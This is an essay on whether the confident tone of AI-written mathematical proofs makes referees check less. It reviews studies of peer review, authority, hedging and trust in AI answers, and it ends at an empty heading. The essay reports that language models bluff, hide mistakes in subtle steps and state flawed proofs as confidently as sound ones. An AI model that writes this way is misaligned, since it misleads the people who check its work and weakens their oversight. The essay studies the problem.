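# Confident tone and expert checking of AI-written mathematical proofs

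## Why a proof's tone can affect how it is checked

A mathematical proof is a written argument showing that a statement must be true, based on definitions and earlier results. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even one because they can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1). Research proofs work the same way over dozens or hundreds of pages, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too. Some of these proofs are first-rate. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, in November 2026. Other AI-written proofs are wrong but tend to be worded just as confidently. Some mathematicians fear that this confident tone, which presents a claim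 as settled whatever its support, makes the people who check proofs less careful.

### What a referee checks

Before a journal publishes a proof, an editor usually asks a specialist, the referee, to judge whether it is correct. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people about this process, 87 of them journal editors. Most papers get a single referee, who knows the author's name. Refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average. Many interviewees said they look for the plan of the argument, go to the few places where they expect trouble, and skip what seems plausible, rather than reading line by line. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because anyone who had worked on the problem knew the difficulty had to be there. Another found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent and "simply believed the second part because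 it was very plausible".

Mathematicians defend selective checking as a way to use limited time. *Accepted proofs* (2023), an essay on how mathematicians come to accept results, notes that a referee who has seen a type of argument before may not feel the need to review every detail. It also puts the final responsibility for correctness on the author.

Mathematicians who read a proof selectively need cues about what to check, and wording is one of them. One interviewee told Greiffenhagen that when a write-up suddenly turns "a little lackadaisical" and the level of detail changes, "I would want every word to be checked". A write-up that keeps the same care and detail throughout doesn't give this cue. The interviewees were recalling how they refereed human authors, and nobody observed them at work, but they did report that prose influences how they check proofs.

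Reviewers sometimes decide on a proof before reading it closely. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how its author sent a long paper to a number theory journal and got it back with a short note. The reviewer had not looked for an error, on the grounds that claimed proofs of that problem almost always hide a subtle one, so no change in tone could have helped.

### Boosters, hedges and "proof by intimidation"

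Authors deliberately leave routine steps out of proofs, which would otherwise be too long to follow, and cover each gap with a stock phrase. Linguists call words that assert certainty "boosters" and words that signal doubt, such as "I have not checked this step", "hedges". Readers must take something different on trust with each of the common mathematical boosters.

| Booster | What the reader takes on trust |
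|---|---|
| "Clearly, …" | The step follows at once from the lines just before it |
| "It is easy to see that …" | A competent reader could fill in the missing lines quickly, and the author has done so |
| "By a standard argument, …" | A known method exists, and its conditions hold in this case |
| "It is well known that …" | Someone has proved the result, in the form that this proof needs |

Referees are usually right to trust a step marked "clearly", but the word reads the same when the step is wrong. For example, the functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, are all continuous, meaning their graphs are unbroken. As the power grows, their values approach 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where they stay at 1, so the limit has a jump there. A proof that includes the line "each function in the sequence is continuous, so clearly the limit is continuous" would therefore be wrong about this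 sequence. The line is true for sequences that converge uniformly, which means the functions close in on the limit at all points together, and an author would word it identically in both cases. A referee in a hurry reads "clearly" and moves on. If the author had instead written "I have not checked that the convergence is uniform", the same referee would have known exactly where to look.

Mathematicians jokingly call the abuse of boosters "proof by intimidation". Gian-Carlo Rota credited the phrase to Mark Kac, who used it of William Feller's lectures. By Rota's account, Feller went red and raised his voice when a listener pointed out a glaring mistake. *Proof techniques* (Angluin, 1983), a spoof list of proof methods, reduced the technique to two words, "trivial" or "obvious". More recently, Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* applied the phrase to AI in its headline. The meaning has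 changed, since Feller's audience gave in to an eminent man in the room, whereas a reader of AI output can be intimidated only by the text.

Researchers who grade AI proofs already treat words that express certainty as a warning. The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large study of AI-written proofs, had instructions to fail a proof that calls a step trivial when it is not immediately obvious why, and to assume that the model could not derive the step. The grader's prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) includes the warning that "LLMs often bluff, hiding their mistakes in subtle areas". *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) uses a proof-writing prompt that asks the model to state clearly which steps it is unsure of. Journal referees can be just as suspicious of confident wording, but they cannot copy the whole grading method, because the *Open Proof Corpus* judges had a correct solution to compare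 with the proof, and no such solution exists for a new theorem.

### The chain of claims, and what travels with tone

The fear about AI-written proofs is really three claims, each resting on the one before:

1. The model writes a flawed proof in the same confident tone as a sound one.
2. The tone leads the reader to check less, or to accept more.
3. An error survives that the reader would otherwise have caught.

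Any of the steps that lead from a confident tone to an undetected error can fail. A reader made less careful by the tone may still notice the error, or a later mathematician may find it when trying to use the theorem.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a plausible cause of the model's confident tone. In this training method, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters prefer confident answers, training will make such answers more common, which is consistent with how seldom models admit failure.

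How tone affects readers is harder to establish, because it usually comes with polish and length, which may also affect them. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided work on Banach spaces, reports that improvements in AI output were "most immediately apparent in matters of form", such as clarity and organisation, though they reached the substance too. But a proof can be well organised without being confidently worded, or the reverse. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI proofs were verbose and kept returning to local details. A referee with ten hours to check a proof has less time for each line if the proof is long, whatever its tone.

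The author's reputation may also affect how closely a proof is checked. Greiffenhagen's interviewees expected referees to read established authors less closely than recent PhDs, so when a famous mathematician writes "clearly", readers also have the mathematician's track record as a reason to trust it.

The label "AI" may instead make readers distrustful. Hadari and Koberda report in *The Work of Mathematical Production* that a journal asked one of them in September 2026 for a quick opinion on a paper, and he came to suspect that AI had generated all of it. He instinctively wanted to hold it to different standards, and doubts about its correctness did not explain the feeling. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, quoted in Kontorovich's *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), feels "far less motivated to read the paper properly" when its text comes from something that believed only that the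 words were plausible. Such distrust leads to less checking, but a reader who puts a paper aside because of it hasn't accepted the paper's errors.

### Tao's broken signal

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, has argued that tone and polish used to help referees judge a proof, but that AI has made them useless for this. He told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible writer and "would emphasize the wrong things", but that "AI has broken that signal". Klowden and Tao (2026) explain in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that experienced mathematicians form an impression of an argument, which they call its "smell", well before they have checked individual steps. This works tolerably with human authors, because people with good mathematical intuition tend to write convincing proofs that are largely correct, and people without it leave enough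 oddities to put a reader on guard. Referees have relied on smell more, perhaps too much, as papers have grown past a hundred pages. This breaks down with language models because their developers design them to produce text that looks as close as possible to correct human proofs, so the output can be "superficially flawless" and still contain an elementary blunder.

An example with invented numbers shows how tone can stop being informative. Suppose human authors write 1,000 proofs, half of them sound, and use a confident tone in 90% of the sound proofs and 40% of the flawed ones. That gives 450 sound and 200 flawed proofs in a confident tone, so a proof in that tone has a 69% chance of being sound, up from 50% for all the proofs. A hesitant tone is even more informative, since only 50 of the other 350 proofs, or 14%, are sound. Now suppose a model writes the 1,000 proofs, half of them again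 sound, and uses a confident tone in 98% of both kinds. There are then 490 sound and 490 flawed proofs in a confident tone, so the chance stays at 50%, but a reader who interprets the tone as they would a human author's will estimate it at 69%.

This argument holds even if models are good at mathematics. If 95% of a model's proofs were sound, a confident one would have a 95% chance of being sound, a much better rate than that of the human authors in the example, but its tone wouldn't help anyone find the other 5%. Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, and would not rely on it, because finding the bad one means reading them all. Readers normally sort papers by the quality of the exposition, the handling of edge cases and the plausibility of the claims. Kontorovich argues that these cues no longer separate good papers from bad when one machine writes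 all hundred.

AI-written proofs may have noticeable stylistic faults. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes write-ups that dwell on trivialities and hurry past, or even obscure, the most novel parts of the argument, which is close to the fault Tao expected of a terrible human mathematician. But such faults don't help a reader tell sound proofs from flawed ones if both have them to the same degree. A rough measurement in *SnapJudge* (2026) suggests this may be the case. Three automatic detectors of AI-written mathematics flagged correct AI proofs as AI-written at rates only a few percentage points below those for incorrect ones. This evidence is indirect because the detectors look for authorship, not errors, and a human expert might notice something they miss.

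The position of the errors matters too. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao describes AI mistakes as hard to spot but "really stupid" once found, and of a sort no human would make. Tao was talking about earlier and weaker models, but if the pattern persists at all, a referee who checks the steps where a human author would have gone wrong and skips the routine lemmas could miss such errors. Referees have had some reason to accept "clearly" from a human author. In Buzzard's forum thread *Discussion* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl explained that skipping has been fairly safe with human work because the missing argument can often be filled in, and the theorem is often true even when its proof contains a mistake.

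One reply to Tao is that once referees know a model's tone carries no information, they can ignore it, and it will stop doing damage. That seems right but incomplete, because referees will also have lost a shortcut and will need to replace it in a job that already takes a day or more per paper.

### Two ways for checking to get worse

A confident tone could change a referee's verdicts in two ways. It could lower the referee's acceptance threshold, making them more likely to accept any proof, sound or flawed. It could also reduce their sensitivity, which is how well they tell sound proofs from flawed ones.

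Suppose a referee normally accepts 90% of sound proofs and 40% of flawed ones. If confident wording raises those figures to 95% and 55%, the referee is accepting more proofs of both kinds. If it raises only the second figure, to 55%, the referee is accepting more flawed proofs but no more sound ones.

Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory. In this model, each proof gives the referee an impression of how sound it is. The impressions from flawed proofs form a bell curve, and those from sound proofs form another of the same width, higher on the scale. The referee accepts any proof whose impression falls above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it by converting the acceptance rates for sound and flawed proofs into positions on a standard bell curve, then subtracting the flawed figure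 from the sound one.

| Referee | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 40% | 1.53 |
| More lenient | 95% | 55% | 1.52 |
| Less able to tell | 90% | 55% | 1.16 |

Leniency barely changes d′, but in the last row d′ falls by about a quarter. Tao's argument concerns an extreme case of that fall. A referee who judged by tone alone would accept 90% of the sound and 40% of the flawed human-written proofs in the earlier example. The same referee would accept 98% of both sound and flawed proofs from the model, so d′ would be zero.

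Both of the altered referees in the table accept 55 of every hundred flawed proofs. An experiment that used only flawed proofs could not distinguish the lenient referee from the one who has trouble telling sound proofs from flawed ones, so a good test has to include sound proofs as well. The remedies also differ. An editor can ask a lenient referee to be stricter. If a referee has trouble telling the proofs apart, being stricter means rejecting more sound proofs for each flawed one stopped. Better information would help that referee, and it could come from more time, hedges that mark the weak steps, or a proof assistant. A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formally written proof against axioms and earlier results, so the word "clearly" cannot stand in for a missing step.

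## Experiments with mathematicians: does the author's name change the verdict?

An author's name, like a confident tone, might sway the reader of a proof without changing the mathematics. The name is easier to study because an experimenter can add or remove it and leave every other word alone. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos did this with 475 research mathematicians in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009). A famous name made informal arguments more persuasive to them. Referees check deductive proofs, in which every step has to follow from what came before, and a famous name did not make these more persuasive.

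### Ratings with and without a famous name

The first of their three experiments ran online, with 190 mathematicians at Australian and British universities and 194 undergraduates at three British ones. Each person read three arguments and, after each one, used a slider to rate how persuaded they were, from 0% (not persuaded) to 100% (totally persuaded). Whether the reader saw a line naming the source was randomized separately for each argument.

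One argument was heuristic, making its conclusion likely without proving it. It supported the conjecture that a million sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. The digits behave as if they were random, and an endless random sequence would eventually contain such a run. Its named source was Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge. Another argument was a picture that J. E. Littlewood, a celebrated British analyst, had offered as the whole proof of a theorem about applying a function repeatedly. Only the third was deductive, a textbook proof by induction that the nth prime number is at most 2^(2^(n−1)).

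The second experiment, with 71 mathematicians at American universities, replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya, whose name has far more authority than a textbook's. The third, with 214 mathematicians, used the textbook proof again but changed the instructions. Some earlier participants had apparently rated whether a journal would publish the argument, so the new instructions asked participants how far the argument alone persuaded them that the claim was true. The table gives the mathematicians' average ratings, first without the name and then with it.

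| Argument and source | Kind | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevens in π (Gowers) | Heuristic | 35.8 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 40.0 | 24.2 → 35.8 |
| Repeated function (Littlewood) | Picture | 36.1 → 53.4 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 36.2 → 47.6 |
| Size of the nth prime (textbook) | Deductive | 82.2 → 80.3 | – | 90.4 → 83.9 |
| Area under a polynomial (Pólya) | Deductive | – | 78.7 → 78.7 | – |

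Including the author's name raised the scores of the informal arguments by 10 to 24 points, and all six gains were statistically significant. Going by the test statistics and group sizes, the gains were between 0.33 and 0.73 standard deviations, which are small to fairly large effects. None of the differences for the deductive proofs was significant.

Students reacted differently to the picture. Gowers's name raised their average rating for the heuristic argument from 46.1 to 50.8, but they rated the picture slightly lower with Littlewood's name (34.3) than without it (40.8), a difference that could be chance. Thirteen of the 36 students who commented on the picture objected that a picture isn't a proof, compared with 2 of 35 mathematicians. Many students had already made up their minds, so it hardly mattered to them who had drawn the picture.

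Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that an author's name affects readers only insofar as they still have doubts after reading the argument. One mathematician explained that a reputable author "would tell us if he knew of any evidence" to the contrary. The deductive proofs left readers with little doubt, so a name could make little difference. The same model predicts that a name would also sway mathematicians judging a proof if it were extremely difficult or they were short of time, but Inglis and Mejia-Ramos did not test this.

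That prediction matters for refereeing. A referee who works through every step is in much the same position as the readers of Pólya's proof. One who skips the second half of a paper because it looks plausible, as one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees did, still has some doubt and may resolve it by relying on the author's reputation. The results on the informal arguments could be a better guide to that referee's judgment, even though the paper is deductive.

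The evidence on deductive proofs is also weaker than it looks. Only 60 people rated Pólya's proof, so the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points either way, and the experiment could have missed an effect as large as most of those for the informal arguments. The textbook comparisons are more precise, but few mathematicians would defer to an undergraduate textbook. Neither deductive proof contained an error, so the experiments didn't test whether a famous name makes errors harder to spot.

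These experiments varied the author's reputation but not the tone. Every reader of the picture argument saw Littlewood's introduction to it, "The only proof needed is", which is about as strong a booster as an author could write. Mathematicians who did not know Littlewood had written this still gave the argument less than 40 on average in all three experiments. The phrase clearly did not persuade these mathematicians by itself, but its effect is unknown because no reader saw the argument without it.

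### The same gaps from a colleague and a student

Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, found that authorship affected how mathematicians judged deductive proofs. They interviewed nine mathematicians at one American university about three short proofs with small omissions, such as an undefined variable. They presented each proof first as a colleague's lecture material, then as a student's work. Most accepted the proof from the colleague and were more critical of the same text from the student. One admitted reading the colleague's version on the assumption that it would be "correct and good". Five said the gaps were not much of a problem in a lecture, and one of them praised an omission for making students think.

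Part of this difference is reasonable. A lecturer can leave a step to the class, but a student has to show that they can do it, so the mathematicians were judging the two versions by different standards. Everyone also saw the colleague's version first, and nine people are too few to measure an effect. But the interviews illustrate how a reader can take a gap as a sign of competence, assuming that a trusted author who leaves out a step could supply it. A reader may assume the same when an AI-written proof replaces a step with "by a standard argument", even though the model may not be able to do that step. The omissions in these proofs were harmless, so the study doesn't show whether the mathematicians would have overlooked a gap that concealed an error.

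### Where experts look in a short proof

The strongest evidence that confident prose does not mislead experts comes from a laboratory at Loughborough University. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged whether six short proofs were valid. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes. All 12 mathematicians rejected all three, while the students accepted them about half the time (28 of 54 judgements).

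One of the flawed proofs was meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It depends on the claim that any number with remainder 1 must have a prime factor with remainder 1 too. This is false because 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. The rest of the logic is fine, and the author states the false claim as flatly as the true ones. Eight of the 18 students accepted the proof. The mathematicians all caught the error, even though Inglis and Alcock had told them that someone had submitted the proof to a popular mathematics journal.

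The eye movements help to explain how. Mathematicians moved their gaze from one line to another 79 times per proof on average, compared with 53 times for students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the proof about primes, mathematicians went back and forth more often at steps that needed a justification than at other steps, and this difference was about three times as large as it was for students. They spent 45% of their time on formulae, against 55% for students, which left a larger share for the words that express the logic. A reader who met an unsupported claim and looked for the reason behind it would behave this way.

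It is also slow. The mathematicians spent roughly 13 minutes on the six proofs, about 45 lines in total. At that pace, a 70-page paper with 40 lines per page would take about 14 hours, longer than the eight to ten that referees spend on average, and research mathematics is far harder than these proofs. A perfect score on short proofs is therefore weak evidence about the pages that a referee skips. Even on short proofs, 36 correct rejections out of 36 are compatible with a true miss rate of several per cent.

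Inglis and Alcock also found reason to be cautious about mathematicians' accounts of how they read. In interviews that Keith Weber published in 2008, several mathematicians described skimming a proof for its structure before going through the details. Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking data showed no sign of this. On average, mathematicians did not look at the last line until half their reading time had passed, and one who claimed to scan ahead had not done so. The proofs may have been too short to need skimming, or experts may be poor observers of their own habits. The accounts of selective refereeing that Greiffenhagen collected may be unreliable for the same reason, although reading every line is less practical in the longer papers that referees read.

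Weber had also watched eight mathematicians check proofs while thinking aloud, and saw that they sometimes filled a gap by trying an example, even a single one, instead of deducing the step. This is quick and often works, but it can lead them to accept a false general statement. The line about remainders, for example, holds for 5, 13 and 25 but fails for 9 and 21, so someone who tested only the first three would miss the error.

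### When mathematicians disagree about a proof

The other three proofs in the Loughborough study had no such clear mistake, and the 12 mathematicians split over them 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6. Some objected to the presentation. Others had mathematical objections, for example that a calculus proof did not make clear how it defined the logarithm and the exponential function, and so might be relying on facts it had not justified. Weber's eight participants had agreed more. They were unanimous on two of four elementary proofs, and one or two dissented on each of the others.

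Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Mathematicians who rejected it were more confident in their verdict than those who accepted it.

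The readers who split over the proof may all have noticed the same gap and disagreed about whether an author may leave it, rather than half of them having missed an error. Either way, if a journal relies on one referee, the choice of referee can decide the outcome. Those who accepted the argument were also less confident than those who rejected it. If mathematicians tend to accept proofs while still somewhat unsure, an author's name, or conceivably the tone, could reassure them. This is speculation, since every participant judged the same argument.

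Disagreement may also be less common than these examples suggest. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) reports a strong consensus that typical proofs using standard methods are valid. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), agreement in that study exceeded 98% on three of the five arguments, and only a visual argument and a computer-assisted one caused real division. Mathematicians seem to agree about ordinary proofs and plain errors. Their verdicts are least predictable when an author has left something unsaid, which is also where boosters such as "clearly" usually appear.

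### Trusting a result that others have read

An error that the referee misses can also get past mathematicians who later use the theorem, because many of them do not check the proof from scratch. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians and, drawing also on Weber's earlier interviews, identified three reading strategies: going line by line, breaking the proof into large pieces and asking whether they fit together, and relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read it. They then surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs: further evidence from a survey study* (2014), and the answers largely agreed with the interviews.

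Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (2014), go further and challenge the view that mathematicians become certain of a theorem only by deduction. They argue that some mathematicians are sometimes highly convinced by an authority or by examples, and sometimes not fully convinced by a proof they have read. They consider it sensible to rely on an authority when the authority is good. A mathematician who needs a theorem to prove another can usually spend their time better than by repeating a competent referee's work.

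This reasoning led to the right conclusion about Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos recount how one mathematician argued in 2006 that the proof had to be right, because so many experts would have found a mistake by then and because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable. But the appeal to other readers only works if enough of them have checked the proof, and the referee of a new manuscript is often the first outsider to read it. The journal editors Greiffenhagen interviewed valued peer review because it "adds a bit of certainty", but accepted that it cannot guarantee correctness. If later readers treat it as a guarantee, an error that one referee missed could go unnoticed for a long time.

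### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether the mere look of mathematics impresses people. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. He recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market and asked them to rate the quality of two studies from 0 to 100 based on their abstracts. One study was about food sharing in a foraging community, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. He chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence that made no sense there, with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

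| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two gains were statistically significant. The most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson thought the people it impressed lacked the training to see that it was meaningless, though he had not tested that explanation. He also cites an experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

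A sceptic of the fear about AI-written proofs can fairly cite these results alongside the eye-tracking study, because people who understand the material seem to judge it by its content, and referees are specialists. But Eriksson's scientific group combined mathematics with all of science and technology, and 88% of his participants overall had a master's degree as their highest qualification, so the group was not equivalent to a panel of referees. Participants were also rating the quality of abstracts, which is quite different from looking for an error.

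Eriksson's result also raises a difficulty for the sceptic. If understanding protects a reader, that protection should weaken where a specialist's knowledge runs out. A number theorist refereeing a proof that borrows a technique from probability may be an expert on most of the pages and closer to a layman on the rest. No participant in Eriksson's experiment was in quite that position, so this is a guess.

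### The missing test of wording

None of these studies varied the confidence of a proof's wording while keeping the mathematics the same. They therefore don't directly test, for either human-written or AI-written proofs, the central claim that a confident tone makes expert readers check less or accept more.

The closest study is *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos. In two experiments, mathematicians and successful undergraduates found a visual argument significantly more persuasive when text described the picture than when it appeared without text. So the words around a piece of mathematics can change how experts judge it, even if they only describe what is already on the page. But the description may have helped readers understand the picture, which would be a good reason to find the argument more persuasive. The researchers also did not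 compare a confident description with a hesitant one.

Work on AI-written proofs has looked at other questions. *QEDBench* (2026) measures how far language models depart from human experts when grading university-level proofs, and finds a systematic gap. Other researchers have varied how certain an AI system sounds, but they tested general readers of its answers rather than mathematicians checking proofs.

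A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers would take a set of sound proofs and a set of flawed ones and write each proof in two versions, one full of boosters and one in neutral prose. Both versions would have the same steps and length, and neither would name an author. Mathematicians would see one version of each proof, chosen at random, then give a verdict and point to any error they had found. The neutral version could not have hedges only at the flawed step, because that would show readers where to look. Researchers should run a separate experiment with hedges at the weak steps to test whether honest wording helps.

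If boosters raised the acceptance of flawed proofs from 40% to 55%, as in the earlier example of a lenient referee, such an experiment would need about 170 verdicts on flawed proofs in each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need at least as many again on sound proofs. This is feasible for short proofs. The 190 mathematicians in the first authority experiment gave more than 540 ratings between them, without pay.

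The errors would have to be subtle, though, because if experts caught every mistake, tone could not affect their verdicts. Longer proofs would be more realistic, but the work of checking them grows quickly. Scientific American reports that the organisers of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, paid expert graders and brought them to Harvard for two days of intensive review. An experiment on tone would need many times that effort, because each proof would have to go to enough readers to compare the two wordings.

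## Experiments with wording: how stated certainty changes trust in AI answers

Researchers have tested how stated certainty affects trust in short AI answers, but not yet in AI-written proofs. They vary how certain an answer sounds, keep everything else as constant as they can, and measure how readily people accept it. Most of the questions are medical or trivia, and few of the readers are experts. Hedges usually make these readers less trusting. They are less reliable at helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and they help most when they appear in the wrong answers.

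### Hedges on random answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people cannot answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One group worked without AI, and the others saw answers from an invented AI search engine, four of which were wrong. One of the AI groups saw only plain answers. In the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

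First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%, and average confidence in its answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. The share of correct final answers rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction (77.6%, 3.80 and 67.9%), but none was statistically significant. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

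Readers who accept too many AI answers can become more accurate just by becoming stricter, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues allows a rough check for this because it separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. In the table, "accepted" means the participant gave the same answer as the AI, and d′ is the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier. The estimates behind d′ have wide margins of error, so small differences in it mean little.

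| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (answers that happened to match) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
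| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Within the first-person group, a hedge on an answer made people less likely to accept it, whether it was correct or incorrect, and left d′, their ability to tell the two apart, almost unchanged. The impersonal hedge may have lowered d′. Hedges placed at random would be expected to reduce trust in this way without improving discrimination.

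Even when an answer carried no hedge, the first-person group accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only plain ones, and no fewer right answers. Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful throughout. When an answer was hedged, 34% reported relying on their own web search, compared with 23% when it was not.

People without AI were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw plain AI answers. About 93% of the first group relied on their own web searches, compared with 19% of the second. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from people reading the AI's answers instead of searching. That is an effect of having an answer, whatever its tone. The AI was also wrong unusually often by design.

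### Hedges on the wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a later experiment that put hedges where they were needed. It used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks one out and places it, but the person cannot see which piece it picked. In the experiment, 210 participants watched recordings of these exchanges and said whether they would accept the move.

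When participants saw only the AI's original message, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and, on wrong moves only, a hedge. Participants now accepted 36% of wrong moves and 74% of right ones, which raised d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, from zero to about 1. Part of the gain came from the descriptions. Length does not explain the hedge's effect, because messages with and without it were almost equally long.

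This was a real improvement in telling right moves from wrong ones, but the researchers had placed the hedges knowing which moves were wrong. In another version they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at picking out errors. Participants deferred to these hedges too, and made no better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good. The phrase "I have not checked this step" would help a referee only to the extent that the steps it marks are more likely to fail than the others.

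### What readers miss, and what length adds

A model's internal confidence can predict its errors better than it did in the puzzle. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that confidence reaches readers. They compared the probability a model assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see, with readers' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. Across two experiments, 301 people rated 40 answers each.

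One of their measures, the calibration gap, is based on how well confidence matches accuracy. If readers are 90% confident in a batch of answers and only 60% are right, they are off by 30 points. The researchers averaged these errors over all levels of confidence and found that readers' errors were much larger than the model's. On multiple-choice questions, readers mainly overestimated how often the model was right.

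The other measure, the discrimination gap, compares how well the models' own probabilities and readers' confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Each is scored by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is guessing. The models' probabilities scored between 75% and 78%. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60%, so the explanations conveyed little of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

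In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the wording and the length of the explanations. Readers were most confident after "I am sure", less confident after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and in short ones than in a bare statement of the answer. For one model, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. The extra words did not help readers pick out the errors. Readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. This matters for proofs because a referee could mistake a long argument for a thorough one.

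The researchers then simulated wording that followed the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two matched. Both gaps narrowed, so hedging improved discrimination in this simulation, but nobody used a system that worked this way. The doubtful explanations also often gave reasons for doubt, so some of the reasoning varied along with the tone.

When the model's wording matched its confidence, participants knew which answers to doubt, but their accuracy stayed the same because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

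In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), readers without that knowledge relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones when the answers linked to sources. They also treated inconsistencies within an explanation as a sign of unreliability. A model that writes more smoothly will produce fewer of these inconsistencies, whether or not its answers improve.

### A plain statement counts as a confident one

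An answer can sound certain without a phrase like "I'm certain". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's replies to hard questions about capital cities. The replies broke off before the answer, so people had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time both after openings like "I'm certain it's" and after plain ones like "The answer is". After a hedge, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time.

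Most sentences in a proof are plain statements. If mathematicians read them as these participants did, a proof would sound about as certain with every "clearly" deleted. An experiment that compared boosters with neutral prose might then find no effect, even if tone matters a great deal. A comparison with a hedged version would reveal more.

Human raters seem to favour plain statements as well. Zhou and colleagues found that, in the human preference datasets developers use to train models, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. Raters also slightly preferred plain text to text with words that stress certainty. This supports the idea that training on human ratings makes models sound certain, but suggests that it does so mainly by discouraging hedging.

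A hedge also lowers trust less when hedges are common. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual speakers similar trivia questions in English and in another language. Hedges are more common in Japanese than in English, and the same people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English equivalent. Models also hedged more in Japanese, which roughly offset this. If a model hedged at every lemma, mathematicians might likewise learn to ignore its hedges.

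### Why listeners trust confidence, and when they stop

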